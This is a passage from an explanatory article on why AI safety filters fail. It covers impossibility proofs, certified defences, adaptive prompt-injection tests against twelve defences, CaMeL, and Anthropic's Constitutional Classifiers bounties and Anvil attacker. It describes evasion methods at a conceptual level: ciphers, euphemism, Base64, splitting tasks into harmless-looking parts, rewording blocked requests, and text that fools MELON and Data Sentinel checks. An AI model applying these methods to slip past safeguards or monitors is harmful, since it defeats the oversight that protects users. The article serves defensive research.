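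The theorem proves only that at least one model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues design a model that detects hidden puzzles and carries out the requests inside, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is therefore broader than the proof, as is the researchers' own conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety. They have ruled out a method of building fast filters that works for every model, but a particular filter might still protect a particular model.

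*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) discusses a similar objection to earlier cryptographic results: ordinary training is "not a cryptographer" and won't produce such elaborate concealment by accident. The paper hypothesizes that safety training could sometimes have a comparable effect. Simpler gaps between model and filter do exist, such as requests in Base64 that only the model can read. The theorem does not cover filters with access to the model's internal activations, so monitors that detect a harmfulness signal there may be a way around it.

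Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, including filters with more computing power than the model. In that proof, deciding whether a reply is harmful is too hard for the filter, so the result has little bearing on obviously harmful replies.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another limit, for defences that rewrite prompts. It considers a wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged and treats nearly identical prompts similarly. Suppose prompts lie on a scale of danger from 0 to 10, and those below 5 are safe. The wrapper leaves 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 unchanged, so without a sudden jump it must also leave 5 unchanged. Under a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises, some prompts above 5 also remain unsafe after rewriting. The proof does not apply to a classifier that blocks prompts instead of rewriting them.

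### Certificates for short edits

Researchers have obtained guarantees by limiting what the attacker may change. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a method called erase-and-check. To protect against hostile text of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

1. Check the whole prompt with an ordinary safety classifier.
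2. Erase the last token and check what remains, then erase the last two, and so on up to 20.
3. Block the prompt if the classifier flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions the classifier checks is the original harmful request. If the classifier recognises that request, the method blocks the attack, whatever tokens were added. The classifier's accuracy on plain harmful requests is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the share of these attacks the method blocks, and it can be measured without running an attack. With Llama 2 as the classifier, this minimum was 92% on a standard set of harmful requests, and the method allowed 97% of safe prompts.

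The guarantee becomes expensive when the attacker can put the tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including any the attacker has added, the numbers of versions to check are:

| Where the attacker can add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10^20 |

At a million checks per second, the scattered case would take about 22 million years. Even with a small, fast classifier and no more than six scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues needed an average of 28 seconds per prompt. More checks also give more chances for false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, and the errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless prompts and 1,811 would reject 84%. In practice the errors are related. A classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained on partly erased prompts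 still allowed about 98% of safe prompts when checking for an inserted block anywhere in the prompt.

Erasing tokens can undo an addition but not a paraphrase. If an attacker adds gibberish to "Name the killer", one of the shortened versions is the original request. But erasing tokens from "Whom do the police arrest on the final page?" never produces "Name the killer". To extend the guarantee to paraphrases, either the method would have to recover the original request from any rewording, or the classifier would have to detect every rewording, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve.

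Randomised smoothing is another way to obtain a certificate. The defence makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the results. SmoothLLM, the best-known version for jailbreaks, changes random characters. If each of N copies independently defeats the attack with probability a, the vote defeats it with probability

Σ C(N, t) × a^t × (1 − a)^(N−t), summed over every t from N/2 to N,

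where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With ten copies, the vote raises an a of 0.8 to 99.4%, but it lowers an a of 0.3 to 15%. To guarantee a high a, the original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success fades gradually as more characters change. It proposes a certificate that allows for a small chance that the attack survives.

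*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a version that removes random tokens and certifies the decision against a stated number of token edits. If each copy keeps 20 of a prompt's 100 tokens and the attacker has changed five, 32% of the copies contain none of the changed tokens. If a paraphrase has changed 50, only about one copy in 11 million contains none, so almost every vote comes from a copy that includes changed tokens.

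In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested both kinds of defence on fluent attacks such as role play and paraphrase. They sent 100 public jailbreak prompts to six open models. On average, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. These results do not contradict the proofs, because the attacks did not meet the certificates' conditions.

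The averages are rough because four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence. On one of these, DeepSeek-R1 32B, attack success rose to 11% with erase-and-check. That method can only block prompts, so the rise probably came from random variation, the judge or the test set-up. The attacks were also not designed to beat either defence.

A newer approach, described in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), represents prompts as points in a classifier's internal space and defines regions of harmful behaviour there. For certain classifiers, a calculation can either prove that the classifier flags every point in a region or find a point it misses. Such a proof could cover many paraphrases, but a reworded request may fall outside the region, where the proof doesn't apply.

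### Cost and visibility

A theorem that some attack exists may not show how hard it is to find. This objection is strong against the results based on undecidability, which count errors without measuring an attacker's effort. It is weaker against the other two results, because Wolf and colleagues limit the length of the prompt, and the attacker in Ball and colleagues' proof needs little computing power. The main objection to those two results is that real models may not meet their assumptions.

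A filter can also be useful if it forces attackers to behave conspicuously. Extracting a 1,000-character text one bit at a time, at eight bits per character, takes 8,000 requests. If each request has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the account closed, the attacker has about a 0.03% chance of finishing. Glukhov and colleagues recommend user monitoring for this reason, along with access controls, which limit what untrusted text can affect. The effort needed to get past a deployed classifier has to be measured, for example through bug bounties.

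Accuracy on ordinary traffic can't replace such measurements. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter with a tiny average error may still fail against someone who searches for its mistakes. They recommend that a rule about meaning specify a tolerated error rate for a stated use and attacker, rather than promise that a system will never produce a certain kind of output.

Perfect enforcement is sometimes possible if a monitor checks a program's actions as it runs. No algorithm can decide from any given program's code whether it will ever send an email, but a monitor that sees every action can stop the program when it tries to send one. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if it can observe and block every action and the forbidden actions are on a fixed list. This approach is promising against prompt injections that try to trigger an action such as sending a file. It helps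 much less with jailbreaks, because the monitor would usually have to judge what a text means before the user receives it.

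## Tests in which the attack adapts to the defence

Most defences have no proof that they work, so their developers rely on tests. A static test replays a fixed list of prompts, usually ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive test, the attacker observes how the defence being tested responds and changes the prompt until it works or the budget runs out. The same defence can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

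The bookshop could copy 200 spoiler questions from a readers' forum into a blocklist, which would then stop all 200 in a test. A customer who asked who gets arrested would still learn the killer's name. Real defences generalise better than a blocklist, but developers often build them from known attacks and then test them on similar attacks.

Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture's pixels very slightly. Nasr and colleagues recall that defences published at leading conferences regularly failed against variants of simple, known attacks. Training a classifier on attacks gave real protection only when researchers kept generating new attacks against it during training, and then only against attacks of that kind. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*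 that weak evaluations slowed progress even on these "toy" problems, and that the situation is worse for language models. On images, a gradient algorithm that needs little compute usually beats any human attacker. Gradient attacks on text are slow and unreliable, so a thorough test also needs other automated attacks and skilled people.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published adaptive attacks on 12 defences. They used four kinds of attacker and picked the ones they expected to work best on each defence.

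The gradient attacker, GCG, was used on only one defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker proposed a text, received the defended system's output and a score, and revised the text over five rounds. It had 32 of these sessions for each test case and learned from them through GRPO, the training method Tava also used. The search attacker kept a pool of candidate texts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote using the target's outputs and another model's ratings, with a limit of 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 people who took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it worked.

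Eight of the defences were tested against both the search attacker and the human competitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles simulated email, calendars, messages and travel bookings. An attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the attacker's task, such as sending an email to a stranger. The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The static test used one attack template supplied with the benchmark.

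| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 30 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 20 |
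| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 46 |

GPT-5 Mini is an even clearer example of how a static test can mislead. With no added defence, it resisted the template every time, but the search attacker succeeded in 75% of cases.

### Defences that rely on the model

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching add markers or reminders to the prompt. In their summary, Nasr and colleagues say the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% under static attack to more than 95% under adaptive attack. The 1% seems to come from testing Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist prompt injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference to the success of either kind of attack. Human competitors produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

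Both methods emphasise the user's task, but neither prevents the model from following instructions in hostile text. If that text presents the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task, a reminder of the task doesn't help. A third prompting defence, RPO, uses gradients to tune a protective prompt against known jailbreaks, but the resulting prompt was overfitted to those attacks. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against it 98% of the time, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time.

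Three other defences change the model through training. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attacker succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker made a model trained with StruQ, which also targets injections, print a chosen phrase in every case tested. The same attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench's goals against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.

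All three train on attacks produced by fixed rules and optimisation procedures, and the models did not learn to resist other kinds of attack. Many of the successful texts imitated instructions from the system, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking largely by style. The training slowed the attacker somewhat. The median successful attack took 37 queries on Meta-SecAlign and 14 on Llama 3.3 70B, the model it is based on, but 37 is still very few. Training against an attacker that keeps learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, is closer to what worked for images.

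### Filters and hidden checks

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers that look for injections in incoming text, and Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The search attacker saw each filter's verdict and confidence score. PIGuard held up best, at 71%, but with it in place the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some of its resistance may therefore come from blocking far too much. Protect AI reduced ordinary task completion just as much and stopped fewer attacks.

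Injections that read like office notices are hard for any such filter to catch, because many genuine notes also ask the reader to confirm a delivery or copy in a colleague. Whether such a request is legitimate depends on who wrote it and whether the user wants it done, and neither may be clear from the text. Suppose an assistant reads 50 notes that ask for a routine action, and an outsider wrote one of them in the same style as the rest. A filter that sees only the text would have to block the 49 genuine requests to be sure of stopping the hostile one. More training examples would not help, because the note doesn't contain the information the filter needs.

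Data Sentinel and MELON use a check that the attacker is not meant to know about. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text. This catches text that replaces the model's task, but the reinforcement-learning attacker found text that redefined the task. The model still repeated the key, so the attack passed the check in every case. The target then performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

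The attacker made little progress early in its training against Data Sentinel. Midway through, it found a few texts that partly worked and then improved quickly. Researchers who had stopped earlier would have reported that the defence was robust.

The MELON defence runs the assistant twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the documents and other results the assistant's tools returned. If the assistant takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from those results, not the user. With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked. With that knowledge, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it could write text that had no effect in the second run. Anyone who reads the MELON paper has the same knowledge, so a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret.

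### People compared with the search program

The human competitors and the search attacker had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a defence with a model. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counts as broken if any of up to several hundred competitors succeeded, whereas the search attacker had one run at each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

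A success rate per submission would make the defences look much stronger. With Gemini 2.5 Pro using extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. The published rate is 0.0% for three pairings of a model and a defence, although Nasr and colleagues state that competitors beat every challenge. Rounding could explain this, and so could the stricter rule used during the competition, which counted an attack only if the assistant also finished the user's task. A rate of 0.4% may be enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

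Several defences appeared to make attacks more likely to succeed. On one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks text should not make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how often they resubmitted texts that worked.

### Limits of the results

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers generous budgets and gave the search program feedback that an outsider may lack, including the filters' confidence scores. Without those scores, an attacker would probably need more queries, and account monitoring might stop the attack before it succeeds. But most successful searches took well under 100 queries, so success rarely depended on having a budget of 800.

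The study mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas companies combine several. Its closest test to a layered defence placed each filter in front of Meta-SecAlign. The search program still succeeded in 64% of cases with PIGuard and 82% with Model Armor, so two layers worked better than one but still failed in most cases. The study did not test account monitoring or Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that has been tested in large bug bounties.

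The figures also cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks, models and attackers differed. For example, the 100% for Circuit Breakers refers to harmful answers, while the 96% for Meta-SecAlign refers to an assistant's actions. Results were lower for GPT-5 Mini than for the other models, ranging from 47% to 81% depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these results but did not test this.

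### Re-tests since 2025

Others have found the same pattern. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts an earlier test by Zhan and colleagues, who broke eight injection defences, each more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven of the 12 defences on small models. With Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Part of that gap may be artificial, because the static rate covers 420 cases, but to save computing time the team measured the adaptive rate on only 40, which they had picked for being vulnerable.

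*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. When trained with standard GRPO, the attacker succeeded on 5% of single attempts, about the same as fixed templates. Almost every early attempt failed, so the attacker had little to learn from and soon began repeating itself. The team then rewarded it for varied wording whenever variety fell too low, and gave rare successes more weight in training. The success rate rose to 87% on single attempts and about 100% within ten. A test that used only the standard method would have made the defence seem to survive an adaptive attack.

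PISmith also did well against GPT-5-nano, a closed model trained to resist prompt injection. On AgentDojo, it succeeded in 24% of single attempts, and in 52% after training on a wider range of tasks. Yin and colleagues tested seven other defences and found none that both resisted PISmith and left the model useful.

Larger models are vulnerable too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes an adaptive attacker that got GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to reveal every secret in their instructions within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all. Anthropic reported that adaptive injections against a coding assistant using Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) quote these figures in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against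 Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

### Repairs from the defences' makers

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who helped create StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, have accepted the criticism and, with Peng, Lian and other colleagues, proposed a successor in *SecOPD* (2026). They argue that earlier training graded each reply as a whole. If an assistant summarises a web page correctly but also follows a hidden instruction on the page to add a sentence about the weather, a single grade cannot separate the correct summary from the added sentence.

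SecOPD grades every token. The model in training replies to the page with the hidden instruction, and a frozen copy of the original model reads the same page without it. Each token in the reply then earns

A = log p(token | clean page, frozen copy) − log p(token | attacked page, model in training).

The summary gets scores near zero, because those words are likely under both models. The weather sentence gets a strongly negative score, because nothing on the clean page makes it likely. The team trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B with this method and with two older methods, then trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

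| Training | Six fixed attacks | Simple adaptive attack | PISmith, within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The simple attack only adapts its formatting to the model, and Meta-SecAlign looks safe by that test. A claim that a defence survived "adaptive attacks" therefore means little unless the attack was strong. SecOPD's 9.0% is a large improvement, and the model remained about as useful as the original. But the 9.0% comes from one attack method, and the separate AgentDojo test, where SecOPD allowed 4.7% of attacks, was static. Peng and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem and expect that better attacks may break their model.

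He and colleagues took a different approach, RETA. Their model learns to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request, which an outsider cannot rewrite. When they added attacks from an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker to the training, most of those attacks used one of two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA rewards its attacker for using new strategies, and each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time. The sample was again small, and an independent team has more reason than the defence's developers to search hard for an attack that works.

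*RAISED* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a test. It ran the PISmith attack against its own defence and others, and in most cases the attacker never had a success to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the optimiser may simply have failed, and it limits its claims to static attacks.

### Restricting what an agent may do

A different approach is to assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known design of this kind. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

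1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program that fetches the notes, summarises them and sends the result.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a summary, a quarantined model reads the notes, but it has no tools and cannot act.
3. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks those labels against fixed rules and allows or refuses the action.

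A hostile instruction in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker could still change the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels exist for such cases, because a rule can forbid sending private data to an address from an untrusted source. Rewording the attack doesn't affect this check.

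Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the plan did not depend on outside text. They caution that such designs suit a limited set of tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and used nearly three times as many tokens. These drawbacks are modest, but AgentDojo's tasks are fairly predictable. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark where the assistant must often follow helpful instructions that it finds along the way. DRIFT is a rival defence from the researchers behind PIGuard, but the result is plausible, since a plan written in advance cannot include a step that the assistant learns about later. Asking the user to approve each such step restores some usefulness,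 but people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

CaMeL also does not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. Its creators showed that an attacker can sometimes learn private information indirectly, for example by causing an error that depends on that information. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped create CaMeL, found another gap that appears when several protected assistants work together. One assistant can include text from a database in its instructions to a second, which then treats the text as trusted. In their demonstration, this led the second assistant to send job applicants' details to an outsider.

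The flaw barely showed in their benchmark results. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL was applied to each assistant separately. A developer who saw only the 0.2% might have dismissed it as noise, but an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. The team fixed the flaw by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. This lowered the rate to zero but made the assistants less useful, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

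Adaptive tests of such designs are still few and weak. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds similar tools, tested Progent, which checks each action against rules that a language model writes and updates. Progent lowered the success of standard attacks on a small assistant from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%. An attack aimed at the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time. It may have done worse than the standard attack because its milder wording was less likely to persuade the assistant, so the result is weak evidence of how Progent would handle a stronger attacker. Narisetty and colleagues identify a harder test they have not yet run, in which the attacker tries to cause harm using only actions the rules allow.

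## Bug bounties, competitions and live traffic

Researchers usually have a few days to attack a prototype of a defence. A bug bounty can run for months, and it pays outsiders for flaws they find in a system close to the one customers use. Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It has run several bounties on its safety classifiers and compared the results with those of its own automated attacker. For one kind of attack, it has also measured success in live traffic.

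### Classifiers trained on reworded requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a pair of filters, one for prompts and one for replies. Their training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they turned such rules into training data:

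1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, separately or in combination.
4. A model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them spread over long conversations.
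5. The classifiers train on these examples and on a large set of harmless queries, which helps to limit false alarms.

The paraphrases and translations address the weakness that Klerings and colleagues found in a model whose safety examples were all commands. A filter trained on many forms of the same request should handle a new form better, although every variant comes from a transformation that somebody thought of in advance.

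The input classifier also learns to block prompts meant to set up a code with the model. The filter in Glukhov and colleagues' argument could not do this because it checked only replies.

The output classifier gives a score after every token, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as the score passes a threshold. Training minimises

λ × (next-token prediction loss) + Σ CE(y, p_t), summed over every position t,

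where y is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of the chance of harm after t tokens. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the truth, and λ sets the weight of the other term. Because the penalty applies at every position, the classifier learns to predict from the opening of a reply how the whole will turn out. In one version p_t is the highest score so far, since the system can't reverse its decision once it has stopped a reply.

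Suppose the bookshop's chatbot describes a last chapter set in a lighthouse and then moves on to the arrest. The score might be 0.1 at the lighthouse and 0.8 when the police arrive. With a threshold of 0.5, the reply would stop at the arrest, before the customer learns who the killer is. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a check that continues to the end can catch later text that the training misses.

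### A bounty and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous non-expert would need one. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps. If a process requires ten answers and a jailbreak gets each one right 80% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right on the first pass is 11%. An expert can spot the wrong answers and ask again, but someone without training can't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

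The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had two months to find one method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The average estimate from usage logs is 4,720 hours of testing, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours is close to the lower bound.

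Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the judges required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, nobody got more than six. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged a reply. Attackers can exploit a failure in either the classifier or the surrounding software, so a test has to include both.

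The prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power for everyday use. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives results for an improved version that covers chemical weapons. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing power needed rose by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase is about 19 refusals, too few to rule out chance. The 4.4% was measured on a fixed set of attacks that Anthropic generated, and many defences with similar results on fixed sets have since failed against attackers who adapt to the defence.

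In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline one, because it needed large changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last. The four shared $55,000. Successful methods included ciphers, role play, prompt injection and replacing dangerous terms with harmless words, a kind of rewording that training on paraphrases had not stopped.

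The two results are fairly easy to reconcile. Anthropic estimates that the 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, people working for 4,720 hours would find none 28% of the time. The bounty's clean result therefore showed that such jailbreaks were rare, not that there were none. This comparison is rough because the two systems and their rules differed, and because the 3,700 hours leave out users who passed no questions. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours.

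The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the information in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could study the accounts that kept triggering them and fix the weak points. The challenge was harder in that participants had only seven days, a limit a criminal wouldn't face.

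### Later versions and outside testers

Anthropic has since replaced the original design with one that evaluates a reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a coded or euphemistic reply can look harmless by itself. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

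Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have also tested the classifiers. They had access to several versions, including ones guarding Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, even though the company had already tested the system heavily.

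UK AISI has since reported an automated attack that it believes was the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and the first to beat the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 without starting from human-written attacks. It advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because defences that examine each interaction separately have difficulty stopping this attack. Proofs about splitting a forbidden request into permitted pieces also support this approach.

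### Anvil and the bounty hunters

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, but it finished in October. It described the resulting system, Anvil, in a technical post in November. The fullest account here comes from a Chinese news report on that post, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

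Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions in parallel to attack the target and its classifiers. Researchers can supply opening ideas, such as splitting a request over several turns or asking in another language. Each session adjusts its next message based on the target's replies. Unlike Anthropic's previous automated attacker, Anvil also has tools for probing the classifiers' scores.

The attacking sessions can't use Claude with its normal safeguards. When the researchers left the safeguards on, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of the sessions, most at the first request. A customer therefore can't easily copy Anvil with the public product, although someone with a capable unguarded model could try. Anvil also tends to succeed more often with a stronger Claude model, so its value to the defender depends partly on Anthropic having better models than the attackers do.

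The main comparison used bounties on Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The bounties covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 question-classifier pairs. Anthropic reports that Anvil beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and tied it on the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties lasted weeks to months.

The score of 23 out of 24 covers the same eight questions repeated for each generation of classifiers, so one good idea could win several pairs. Some of the human entries were also weak. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, and less severe ones for three others. Anvil's access to classifier scores may also explain part of its lead, if the bounty hunters saw only whether the system had blocked them.

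Besides being faster, Anvil produced jailbreaks that were more severe on average than the human ones for the same number of requests, according to 智东西. Anthropic also compared Anvil's three universal jailbreaks with the best two that people had submitted, and Anvil's were more harmful both on average and in the worst case. Five jailbreaks are a small sample, but the result agrees with the others.

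### Strategies that only people found

Anthropic sampled attack transcripts from people and from Anvil to see whether they had found the same weaknesses. Claude described the method used in each transcript and grouped the descriptions into 54 strategies. Of these, 30 appeared in both sets of transcripts, 18 only in the human ones, and six only in Anvil's.

Anvil carried out attacks better than people did, but it used fewer strategies, 36 compared with their 48. It had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. The strategies that only Anvil found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people found. A company that replaced its bounty with Anvil would have missed 18 of the 48 human strategies, more than a third.

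Those 18 strategies could be more dangerous than their median score of 0.38 suggests. Anvil usually did better than people using the same strategy, so Anthropic could give it the 18 it missed and see how high it scores. This inexpensive test would show whether the human ideas were weak or only badly executed.

The counts depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies. A coarser grouping would merge some of the 18 with strategies Anvil did use, and a finer one would split some of the shared ones. Because these are samples, a strategy seen on only one side may have occurred on both. The overlap still allows a rough estimate of how many strategies neither side found.

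### Persuading a guarded model to do the work

A biological weapons test checks whether the model reveals dangerous information. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests required more, because the guarded model had to carry out a whole attack in a simulated environment without setting off the classifiers. One benchmark, ExploitBench V8, has 41 tasks based on old flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Anvil got a guarded Claude Opus 5 to complete most of the tasks across four benchmarks, and needed about 2,800 messages on average for each of the hardest tasks.

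Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. The classifiers made attacks slower and more conspicuous but didn't prevent them. Whether that is enough depends on how soon someone notices an account sending thousands of suspicious messages.

Rewording was one of Anvil's two main methods. Anvil split a task into parts that each looked harmless, then rephrased or translated any request that a classifier blocked until a version got through. More than 84% of sessions included at least five such attempts in a row. This figure counts attempts and doesn't measure how often rewording got a request through. But Anvil could choose its own methods, and it kept using rewording against some of the most heavily tested filters in use. Several versions of one blocked request in quick succession would also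 be a useful warning sign for a monitor.

Anvil completed 118 of 124 tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated attacker completed 75 on a similar budget. This comparison is probably a fairer measure of Anvil's design than the contests with people, because both programs faced the same tasks.

Two teams of outside experts spent over 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Experts also tried 22 of the 24 combinations of six tasks and four guarded models, and reported success on 11. Anthropic read the transcripts and rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had used another model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the code. Anvil succeeded on all 24 under the rule that excluded those nine, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

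The rule makes sense for measuring how well a classifier guards its own model. It is less suitable for estimating risk, since a criminal can get the innocent-looking parts from a well-guarded model and the rest from an unguarded one. As evidence of risk, the nine rejected results are some of the most realistic in the study, and they show why a company can't judge its safeguards without considering what other models will do.

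### Measuring the severity of a jailbreak

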